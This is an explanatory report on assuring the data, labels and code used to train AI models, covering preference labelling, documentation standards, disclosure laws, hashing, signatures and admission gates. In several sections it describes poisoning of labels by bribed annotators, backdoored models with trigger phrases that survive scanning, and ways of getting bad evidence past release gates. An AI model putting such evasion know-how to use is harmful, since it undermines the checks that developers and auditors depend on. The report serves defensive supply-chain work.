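# Assuring the code, data and human labels used to build AI models

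## What goes into an AI model and what an auditor can check

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output fits a large body of examples. The developer assembles the material for this process, which includes code and datasets. The code consists of the programs that collect and clean data and run the training, plus the outside software packages those programs load, which number in the thousands in a typical setup. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US standards agency NIST, defines a dataset as a "collection of data with a shared format", which covers anything from social media posts to photographs of flowers.

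Much of the rest is human judgement. A label is a judgement attached to a piece of data, such as a category, a correct answer or a score. *Annotating data* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis attached to a patient's blood results. A model trained on this data learns to treat the diagnosis as the truth. Chatbot developers also use a looser kind of label, the preference comparison. An annotator (a person who produces labels) reads a prompt and two model answers and records which answer is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a model towards preferred behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks with no right answer to check against, such as choosing the better of two poems.

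A model's finished weights do not record what went into building it. A customer, a regulator or the developer's own security team has to work from provenance, the record of where an item came from, who handled it and what they changed. Assurance means giving these people justified confidence in a claim through evidence they can check. In certification, an assessor formally states that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. The value of that statement depends heavily on the standard. For example, in the base template of the NIST draft, the field for a dataset's composition and provenance is recommended rather than required, so a developer could leave it blank and still truthfully declare conformity.

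### A purchase of 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 preference comparisons from a labelling vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their labels. The vendor assigns 1,000 pairs of answers to each of 100 annotators, so one careless or dishonest annotator can spoil one percent of the data. Each pair gets only one label, with no second opinion unless the developer pays for it, which can get expensive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, required three to five independent annotators for every pair, which would mean 300,000 to 500,000 labels for this order.

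The developer could have sourced the work in other ways. In-house staff work under the developer's own contracts and security rules, and CNIL recommends using them when the data are sensitive. An outsourcing firm supplies a managed workforce, as Scale AI and the translation company Translated did for NVIDIA. On crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, people sign up online for short paid tasks, and the buyer may know little about them beyond their accounts. Expert marketplaces such as Mercor recruit people with particular qualifications. NVIDIA's project set similar requirements through its vendors: a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code.

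Language models also label data. In the pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people label a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human preferences label many more. This is cheap, but the labels carry the labelling model's biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which is often used for labelling, tends to favour its own answers. Having a person review the model's labels is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 labels for subjective tasks, some of them after seeing a model's suggestion. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, and they shifted the labels towards the model's own. A provenance record that lists such labels as "human" is accurate in that a person chose them, but it omits the model's influence.

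### From the instructions to the weights

Each of the 100,000 comparisons starts with written instructions that the developer and vendor agree on. These specify which qualities count, whether annotators may declare a tie, and how to treat an answer that is friendly but wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers make these choices very differently and often don't state their reasons. The developer and vendor can check a label against the instructions, but outsiders usually cannot because labs normally don't release the instructions, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them.

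The vendor then assigns the pair to an annotator. NVIDIA's annotators chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both answers as invalid. They also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words and were forbidden to use language models. A vendor can check who logged in, what qualifications they hold and how long they took. The developer sees as much of this information as its contract entitles it to. Only the annotator knows directly whether they really read both answers, so everyone else has to infer it.

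The developer then uses a script to filter the labels. NVIDIA's team discarded any pair that at least one annotator had marked invalid, kept the three labels that agreed best on each remaining pair, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. This left 40,476 pairs. Anyone with the raw labels and the script can rerun the filter and should get the same pairs. Someone with only the final file cannot see what was removed, which matters when interpreting the quality figures. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and attribute part of it to the filtering.

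The surviving row goes into a data file, and the developer computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Anyone with the file and a trustworthy copy of the hash can then check in seconds whether the two still match.

Training turns the row into a small push on the weights. In the usual method the developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score r. The method assumes that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

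σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent probability of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 88 percent. Each training step shifts the scores towards the answer the annotator chose, with a strength of one minus the probability that the reward model had assigned to that choice. If the reward model already puts answer A two points ahead, a label for A shifts the scores with strength 0.12, while a mistaken label for B shifts them the other way with strength 0.88, more than seven times as much. The developer then trains the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and by that stage no identifiable part of the weights corresponds to the row containing that label.

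Only the developer can watch this run. It can give other people an attestation, which is a signed statement about how it produced a file, tied to the file by the file's hash. In practice the public gets much less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed Google's reports on its early Gemini models and found no figure for the volume of preference data and nothing on whether Google had filtered it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose, covers labelling instructions, the pay and location of data workers, and whether any third party has direct access to the training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop reflects a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new, but that does not obviously explain why only 7 companies submitted reports on themselves, down from 14 the year before.

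### Readable files and trained weights

A model's weights differ in kind from everything used to produce them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes files whose behaviour a person can work out from their contents, such as training scripts, from files that encode behaviour in learned numbers, such as weights. A reviewer can compare a script with last week's version and find the line that someone changed. The same comparison works for a data file, where it might show that row 52,310 favoured answer A yesterday and favours answer B today.

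This only helps if somebody reads the comparisons. Reading all 100,000 at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, so in practice an auditor reads a sample. Even a careful reader sees only which answer the annotator chose and perhaps a sentence of justification.

Comparing two weight files shows that many numbers differ but reveals almost nothing about how those differences affect the model's behavior. Testing the model helps, but only for the situations the tester thought to try. For ordinary software, an independent party can compile the same source code in the same environment and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the published program. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with the program. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this check fails for training. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and chips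 working in parallel do not always add in the same order. These differences compound over millions of steps. Two training runs on the same data therefore end with different weights even if nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not how the developer made it. An attacker who controls the training machines can produce a corrupted model with a valid attestation.

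### Origin, correctness and integrity

Phrases such as "verified data" often combine three claims that need different evidence. Origin is the claim that an input came from the source named in its record. Integrity is the claim that nobody has altered it since. Correctness is the claim that the input is right. A workable definition of correctness for a preference comparison is that a careful annotator who followed the instructions would have made the same choice. It cannot require the winning answer to be true, since that answer may only be the less bad of two false ones.

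An intact file can still have a false record of origin. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 with experience of such work, 44 had seen answers that they took to be model-written. If a model did write such an answer, the hash would still match and the answer might even be good, but the record would wrongly name a human source. The survey counts only what researchers noticed, so it cannot show how often this happens. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast completion, and the paper concludes that reliable detection is not yet feasible. A bare preference comparison, which is a single click, gives a detector even less evidence.

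Labels can be wrong even when real people gave them and nobody altered them afterwards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without a settled opinion, particularly on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This does not show which verdict was right, but it does mean that a perfect record of who labelled what would not have settled the question.

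Data can lose its integrity even when its source is still the one on record. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and put something else at the same address. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, puts the cost of an effective attack on one such dataset at as little as $60. An inexpensive remedy is for the people who compile the list to store a hash of each item, so that users can discard whatever no longer matches. A mismatched hash does not always mean bad data. If an engineer at the developer corrects 50 wrong labels without telling anyone, the dataset fails the integrity check even though its labels are now more accurate.

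### Errors, tampering and leaks

The same bad rows can be accidental or deliberate. If a stretch of the data is reversed, an annotator may have misread the instructions, a script may have swapped the columns for answers A and B, or a bribed annotator may have reversed the labels on purpose. Nothing in the file records the motive, so an investigator has to look at who had access, when the labels changed and whether the wrong ones favour somebody. The distinction matters because honest mistakes mostly don't change in response to checks. Someone who deliberately corrupts labels, a practice researchers call poisoning, may learn which items get a second look and leave those alone.

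Attackers can also get in through code. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the automated build system of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting software to AI models, and published a release with a hidden back door. The release carried valid signatures because the legitimate build system had produced it. It sent cloud passwords and access keys to the attackers.

Theft of that kind is a separate problem from bad data. A leak can expose the prompts, the labelling instructions or the annotators' personal details while leaving all 100,000 comparisons authentic, correct and unaltered. The breach at the vendor Mercor is an example. Leaks can also undermine later labelling. Buyers commonly mix in gold items, pairs whose right label they already know, to measure annotators' accuracy. An annotator who has seen a leaked list of gold items can answer those carefully, click through everything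 else and still get an excellent score.

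## Recording where the data came from

An investigator who finds a run of reversed labels needs to know who produced those rows, when, and from what material. The data file may contain only prompts, answers and choices, so the developer can provide this information only if somebody recorded it at the time. The written record that accompanies a dataset is called a datasheet, data card or dataset documentation, among other names.

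### What to write down

A row in the running example has three sources. A user typed the prompt, a model wrote the two answers, and an annotator chose between them. A useful entry names the chatbot whose logs supplied the prompts, the model versions that wrote the answers, and the vendor that supplied the labels. The description "human preference data" would be accurate but too vague to be of much use.

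Collection dates let an investigator connect bad rows to events. If the vendor changed its instructions on 1 April and the reversed labels start that afternoon, the new instructions are the likely cause. This works only if the developer keeps a date for each row or batch rather than one range for the whole purchase.

A licence is permission from whoever holds rights in the material, while consent is permission from the people it came from or describes. A contract with a labelling vendor may settle who owns the labels but not whether chatbot users agreed to let strangers read their prompts. Answers written by a model can also carry conditions on their use. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, so a developer whose comparison data includes such answers needs to know which rows contain them.

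The filtering entry lists each rule and the number of rows it removed, so that readers can allow for the effect of filtering on any agreement figure. The labelling entry records the version of the instructions, how the vendor recruited annotators, how many people labelled each item, and whether they saw a model's suggestion before labelling.

Every change to the file needs a new version number, a new hash and a line in a change log. If the engineer who corrected 50 labels without telling anyone had recorded the result as version 1.1, the change would have caused no alarm. Finally, the record should list the faults that the developer already knows about. The main one here is that each pair has only one label, so nobody can calculate how often annotators agree.

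### From datasheets to machine-readable files

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrows an idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. It lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer in prose, covering the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Data cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2022, present similar information as a structured summary.

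Prose documentation becomes hard to use when a developer combines hundreds of datasets. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, point out that even if every dataset had a careful datasheet, which is rare, the datasheets would be hard to combine into one readable account. Their alternative works like a bibliography. A program generates a structured entry for each dataset with its sources, licences, creators and links, and developers who merge two collections can join the two lists.

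Croissant is a format for describing datasets that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. It uses a vocabulary with which many websites already describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant file lists the dataset's licence and creators, gives the address and hash of each file, and describes how the files divide into records and columns. A program can therefore load a dataset of annotators' comparisons and find the column that holds each annotator's choice. An extension adds fields for information such as how annotators worked.

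Software can check that a Croissant file has a licence entry and that the hashes match, but not that the licence is correct. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets, generates Croissant files automatically from what uploaders have entered, so the files repeat any mistakes uploaders make.

### NIST's template, filled in

The NIST draft on documentation, AI 300-1, is the most recent attempt to settle what such a record should contain. It dates from July 2026 and was open for comment until 16 September. NIST plans to send a final version through a US committee to ISO, the international standards body, where it may change again. Use of the standard would be voluntary.

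Amironesei and Dunietz offer a base template of seven fields and a longer "default profile" that divides the fields into subfields and makes some of them stricter. A document must include every required field to conform. Developers should normally fill in recommended fields, though a document can conform without them, and may include or omit optional fields. The last column of the table below fills in the template for the running example, with invented details.

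| Field | Base template | Default profile | Entry for the 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Chatbot preference comparisons, version 1.1, with the file's hash; third edition of this record |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended if there is a defined task or a limitation users might miss | Training a reward model for an English-language chatbot; unsuitable for judging medical advice |
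| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can get the data under set terms, otherwise recommended | Internal use only; the vendor contract gives the developer the rights in the labels |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | Prompts from 2025 chatbot logs; answers from two of the developer's own models; one label per pair from 100 annotators, March to April 2026 |
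| Evaluation | Optional | Required if there is a defined task, or if similar data has a public record of harm | The vendor's own acceptance check; no second labels, so no agreement figure |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases | The data team keeps the file; version 1.1 corrects 50 labels |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | The developer's purchasing policy; name of the person who reviewed this record, and the date |

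The default profile requires an entry under composition and provenance, but under the draft's rules this means only that the developer must put something relevant in the field. Among its subfields, data sources, the labelling process and the annotators are recommended. The collection period, the chain of custody, the methods for catching mislabelled items and a signed list of hashes are optional. The only required details are a description of any personal information the developer knows is in the data and, where the data concern events in a particular period, the period itself. A developer could enter "100,000 pairs of text answers with labels", leave out the vendor, and still satisfy the field.

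Documentation for a model can be even less detailed. The training field is optional in the base template, and under the default profile, a developer describing a model's training data may relax the dataset requirements for anything it cannot reveal.

A buyer should therefore check the subfields that matter for the purchase rather than rely on a claim of conformity. The draft also allows anyone to write a stricter profile, and an assessment scheme to turn recommendations into requirements. A profile for purchased labels could require the vendor's name, the labeling instructions, the number of labels per item and a measure of agreement between labelers.

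### Whether the records exist and are true

Mahari and colleagues' 2023 study is still unusual in testing whether published records were correct, although the sites it checked have since changed. The team chose 44 popular collections of training data for language models, containing 1,858 datasets. For each dataset, they gathered every licence listed on Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and the research index Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, rather than to any code published with it.

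The three sites had no licence on record for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. Mahari and colleagues cut this to about 30 percent by checking the papers and project pages, so in many cases the information existed but was missing from the sites. They also report that the sites' labels were too permissive for between 16 and 29 percent of datasets, but this counts a missing licence as more permissive than a restrictive one. A narrower count is easier to interpret. Of the 432 datasets whose creators allowed only non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use. Mislabelling often occurred because uploaders attached the code's licence to the data.

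The team treated OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, which is debatable for people who never agreed to them. The licences it counted as "correct" are also only those stated by the dataset creators, who may not own text they compiled from the web. Repackaging often obscures the original source. Volunteers had to read about 500 papers to find where the text came from, and for some datasets they could trace it only to an undisclosed web page.

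More recent studies cover far more records but mostly measure whether information is present. Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026), in *The Operationalization Gap*, examined 29,000 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face and the research repository Zenodo. They looked for three elements: someone accountable for the dataset, a statement of origin, and a means of tracing the data. People labelled some of the descriptions, a trained classifier labelled the rest, and people reviewed selected cases. Individual elements appeared in some descriptions, but descriptions with all three were exceptionally rare. On Hugging Face, datasets used to train models had better records, but even these seldom had all three. Completeness followed a dataset's popularity more closely than its use in training, although auditors most need complete records for the datasets used in training.

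Records for finished models have similar gaps. For *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) collected the model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models, for everything on Hugging Face in December 2025. About 754,000 of the 2.3 million models had no card. They then compared samples of cards with a September 2025 outline of the NIST templates. Among 39 of the most popular models, 56 percent of cards matched the dataset template, compared with 35 percent of 92 cards from more ordinary models.

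A match here required only one heading, with a quarter of its text overlapping a heading in NIST's outline, so "Training data" above an empty space could pass. Empty spaces seem to be common. After words like "the" and "more" were removed, the two most frequent words across all the cards were "information" and "needed". Hugging Face's blank template contains the placeholder "More Information Needed", and many uploaders have apparently left it in. The word counts have faults (they list "number" as a word that no card uses), but it is hard to see what else would put those two words at the top.

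Large AI companies have more staff to write documentation but, judging by *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, are little inclined to write it. Twenty of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, which is still the latest, concern training data, and the index lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least. IBM scored 95 overall and disclosed six things that no other company did, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download were not reliably open about data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release weights, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for.

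The Index's questions about human labour cover only a company's five largest sources of new human-made data. This limit keeps the task manageable, but it doesn't meet an auditor's needs, because an order of 100,000 comparisons could fall outside a large company's top five and still markedly change how its chatbot behaves.

### What developers must publish by law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models (models suited to many different tasks) to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Shoosmiths' *EU Releases Template for AI Training Data Transparency* explains that the duty has applied to both open-source and proprietary models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. They include requesting documents and evaluating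 the model, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*.

Providers have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which calls it a "common minimal baseline". They describe their data under broad headings such as public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. For web crawls, they list the largest domains, generally the top 10 percent by volume of content. This helps publishers find out whether a company crawled their sites, but it is almost no help in judging whether a batch of labels is sound. The Act's rules on data quality are in Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems.

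California's law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since the start of 2022, including a free one, to post a high-level summary of its training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the twelve topics the summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned the data, and when it collected them. For labelled datasets, the developer must also describe the types of labels, but it does not have to state who produced them, what instructions the labellers followed, or how often the labellers agreed.

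OpenAI's summary shows how little detail a company may think is enough. It groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, including information from users and human trainers, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection. A purchase of 100,000 comparisons would be covered by the words "human trainers" and not listed separately.

The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general statute on unfair competition. Its future is uncertain because Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in December 2025. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal of that decision on 18 November and, according to Popular AI, had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime.

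### The dispute over disclosure

xAI's main objection is commercial. In a news report reposted by SoylentNews, the company argues that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are all trade secrets, and that a rival who learned of an important dataset would simply go and buy it. It also argues that California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that forced publication of a trade secret amounts to taking property without compensation.

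Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's account too general to show that its own datasets were trade secrets. He also rejected the suggestion that consumers have no use for the information, since someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court.

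That last reply proves less than it appears to. Summaries as general as OpenAI's may be harmless to a company because they are too vague to help a rival, but that also makes them of little use to an auditor. California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions. At the hearing, Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, asked them the harder question of how much detail the state could go on to demand. Neither side has had to show what a fuller record would cost or how it would benefit the public.

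Privacy is a more straightforward problem. If the developer published its annotators' countries and qualifications, colleagues might recognise the only cancer specialist on the project. The prompts are even riskier, because people tell chatbots about their health and families. Amironesei and Dunietz add that compiling a record can itself copy sensitive data into places with weaker access controls. Replacing annotators' names with codes solves much of this for them, as long as the vendor keeps the key and can produce it for an auditor.

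A detailed record can also help an attacker. A list of crawled websites shows which domains to watch for expiry, and a precise description of a filter shows how to get past it. But defenders need the same information to trace bad data back to its source, which is one of the arguments for provenance records in the Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025). *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) cites the child sexual abuse images that outside researchers found in a widely used dataset for training image generators. The researchers could find them because they could look inside the dataset. The case supports access to data more strongly than it supports AB 2013, because the high-level summary that the law requires would not have exposed the images.

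Most of these objections concern public release. The NIST draft assumes that customers, business partners and regulators will often receive more information than the public. In the running example, the public might get a paragraph, a customer the completed template, and an auditor the vendor contract and the row-level records under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to rely on the auditor, which is better than relying on the developer alone.

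### Why a completed record is not evidence

All of these documents, from a datasheet to an EU summary, are statements by the organisation that wrote or commissioned them. The NIST draft states in its guidance that a document "should" be accurate, and it only recommends recording who checked the document. The Transparency Index scores what companies disclose without inspecting the data behind it.

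An honest person can write a false record. Suppose the developer copies the vendor's assurance in good faith and writes "100 human annotators, no use of language models". If 30 of those annotators let a chatbot choose for them, the record gives the wrong origin for 30,000 rows, even though every required field is filled in. To find the error, someone has to compare the record with material the developer did not write, such as login times, payments to annotators, or a sample of pairs relabelled by people the vendor did not choose.

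## Signing and tracing code, software packages and data files

A signature does not show that a record is true. If a vendor signs a false statement that no annotator used a language model, the signature proves only that the vendor made the statement about this exact file. The vendor still cannot swap the file unnoticed or later deny making the statement, and an auditor who finds that a chatbot did some of the labelling knows whom to ask.

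The full procedure has six steps. The developer hashes every file, pins every software package to a known version and signs what it produces. It then records each stage in an attestation, lists all the parts in a bill of materials, and uses in training only what passes a policy check.

### Hashing files

Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256, so an attacker who reverses one label cannot hide the change by adjusting another part of the file.

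It helps to hash large datasets in pieces. In a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each row, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one hash remains, which takes 17 rounds for 100,000 rows. If an engineer corrects a label, the developer recomputes only that row's hash and the 17 above it. The vendor could also prove to an auditor that a particular row belongs to the signed dataset by sharing that row and 17 hashes, without revealing the other rows.

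Hashing a dataset of text comparisons takes a second or two, but models are much bigger. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a model a thousand times larger would take about seven hours. Checking the hash only once, on download, would take less time but would not detect later changes to the file, such as those made by the intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

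Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, spreads the hashing across the cores of a graphics chip and checks files as they load. It was up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor for models and 180 times faster for datasets. These are best cases, and a developer can get some of this speedup more simply by splitting a model into many files and hashing them in parallel. Still, the results suggest that hashing time is not a good reason to skip the check before each use.

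### Pinning packages

A typical command to install a software package names the package but not the version, so the installer fetches the newest one. Two engineers who run the same command a day apart can get different code. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages load. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, warns that a list of versions without hashes does not count as a lock file.

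Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, all with documented use in production. The projects directly name 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those load in turn brings the total to 11,508, and the whole set contains about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 projects themselves, nearly four more come from packages that the developer never chose. The true total is higher, because the count does not follow indirect dependencies for projects written in C and C++.

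At 500 lines an hour, one person working full time would need almost 400 years to read all of the code. A developer that pins a package therefore knows that the code is the same as last time, but its staff have rarely read it.

### Signatures and attestations

Traditional signing relies on a private key that the signer has to keep secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing system for open-source software, ties signatures to accounts instead. The signer logs in through an existing account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account, and a public log records the signature. Anyone can then check that this account signed this exact file. But users have to know which account to expect, since an impostor can also get a valid signature with their own account. Sigstore also does not check whether the file is safe, and a signature made by someone who has hijacked the right account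 will still pass the check. The real owner may notice that signature in the log.

An in-toto statement identifies one or more files by hash and contains a signed claim about how they came to be. In the running example, the vendor signs a statement about the file it delivered. The developer's filtering job then signs a statement that it used that file and a script with a particular hash to produce the final training file. Because the hashes match from one statement to the next, an auditor can follow the labels from delivery to training and spot any file that entered without a signed statement. In-toto cannot establish that the signer told the truth about what ran.

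SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it would be to forge a record of how software was built. At level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service, rather than an engineer on a laptop, generates and signs it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent build steps from accessing its signing keys. The levels cover only the build process, so a developer could reach level 3 and still ship badly written code or train on mislabelled data.

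### Bills of materials

The two main formats for a bill of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, started as a way to list software licences, and version 3.0 added sections for AI models and datasets. The security organisation OWASP designed CycloneDX largely for finding vulnerable components, and it also has a version for machine learning. Both can list a model, its datasets and its software packages with a hash for each, so for most developers the choice depends on what their tools and customers already use.

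A bill of materials is most useful when something goes wrong. If a package turns out to be malicious, a developer that keeps a bill of materials for every system can search them all for the bad version in minutes. Neither format guarantees that the list is complete, so a developer can leave out the 100,000 comparisons and still produce a file that passes the format's checks.

### An admission gate for data and models

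This evidence offers no protection if engineers can load files without checking it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every outside file must pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file's format, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans for malicious code. It can also use evidence from running the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and logs the reasons.

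For the 100,000 comparisons, the vendor delivers a plain text file with a signed attestation that gives the file's hash and the version of the labelling instructions. The gate recomputes the hash, checks that the signature comes from the vendor's account, and confirms that the file contains only data in the expected columns. Everything matches, so it allows the file. If the attestation were missing, the gate would quarantine the file until somebody obtained one. If the hash did not match the signed one, a strict policy would block the file, though Tan and colleagues do not specify exactly when to quarantine a file and when to block it.

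Their example is a model that a team downloads from a public site to fine-tune. The model is unsigned, and its file format can run code when someone opens it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite about a hundred models on Hugging Face that researchers in 2024 found to contain malicious code that ran on loading. The gate scans the files and quarantines the model. Its log entry lists what is missing and how to fix it, for example by converting the model to a format that holds only numbers. If the team runs the model in a sandbox and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

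Converting the format removes the hidden program but does not change the weights. A model trained to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase will still do so, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning cannot reliably detect this. The dataset has a similar weakness, since a correctly signed file would pass every check even if a bribed annotator had reversed 1,000 of its labels.

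Tan and colleagues propose an evaluation but report no results. They plan to test the gate on a compromised package, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with hidden triggers, and to measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so their other planned measurements are important. These include false alarms on harmless files and the work that quarantine creates for staff.

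### When an old check no longer applies

Rerunning every check after every change uses a lot of resources, so teams reuse earlier results when they believe nothing relevant has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, studied how often that belief is wrong in public projects managed with DVC, a tool in which developers list the inputs of each step. DVC reruns a step only if its instructions or a listed input has changed.

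Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes from 714 projects. Following DVC's rule avoided 83.4 percent of the work. But in 3.3 percent of changes, DVC would have reused an old result after code or settings behind it had changed, because nobody had listed them as inputs. This happened at least once in 31 percent of projects. When they checked 40 cases by hand, 36 involved a real unlisted input, but the change had plausibly altered the result in only 14, which suggests a serious problem in roughly 1.2 percent of all changes. Steps that evaluate a model, whose results auditors rely on most, were the worst affected.

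One example comes from the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which uses a model to value homes. In January 2024 an engineer corrected one line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. The line was meant to stop estimates falling below 1 but had instead stopped them rising above 1. Because the office had not listed the script as an input, DVC would have kept presenting the old fairness figures as current. The office added its scripts to the lists of inputs that August, and the problem did not recur in the next 141 changes.

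Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used a program to find the code that each step loads and add it to that step's list of dependencies. This reduced stale results from 3.3 to 0.4 percent of changes, and DVC still avoided 81.6 percent of the work. The percentages may not apply to large AI companies, which may be more careful than public projects, but a company whose engineers write these lists by hand can also leave code out.

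Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate and tried nine ways of getting bad evidence past it, such as editing a failed result or letting a team sign off its own test. A gate that only verified signatures stopped three of them. A gate that also checked who had signed, which files the signature covered, and how old it was stopped eight. The ninth, an unlisted input, got past every gate they tried.

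### Four gaps in the AI supply chain

The problem Mukhopadhyay and Nalla describe has a fairly simple fix. Cesarano and Monperrus identify four gaps that are harder to close, because the tools above were designed for ordinary software. The first is that an outsider cannot verify a model's origin by repeating the training. They suggest repeating the steps that do give the same result every time, such as filtering, so that only the training run itself has to be taken on trust.

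Versioning lets a team return to a combination of parts that worked. A lock file does this for software packages, but it doesn't record all the ways the parts of an AI system depend on each other. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a larger model, works properly only with that exact model. If a vendor uses a commercial chatbot to suggest labels, the chatbot's provider can replace the model behind it, and the vendor may be unable to get the old one back.

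Observability means being able to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. Ordinary software often fails with an error message, while a chatbot that has got worse keeps giving plausible answers. Suppose a developer updates the reward model, the safety filter and the chatbot's standing instructions within a fortnight, and users then complain. Unless the developer logged which versions produced each answer, it will struggle to tell which update was responsible.

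Traceability is the ability to list everything that went into a model and everything later built from it. Suppose the vendor discovers that one annotator took bribes. The developer needs to know every model it trained on that person's 1,000 labels, and every smaller model that learned from those models. The researchers who found child sexual abuse images in the image dataset LAION-5B recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But no system recorded which models had been trained on the dataset, so nobody could compile a full list.

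Cesarano and Monperrus blame this partly on in-toto and SLSA, which they say can represent only files with a single parent. That claim seems too strong, since an in-toto statement can list any number of inputs. They also argue, more convincingly, that tracing a dataset across companies requires those companies to share records they have commercial and legal reasons to keep private.

### The LiteLLM compromise

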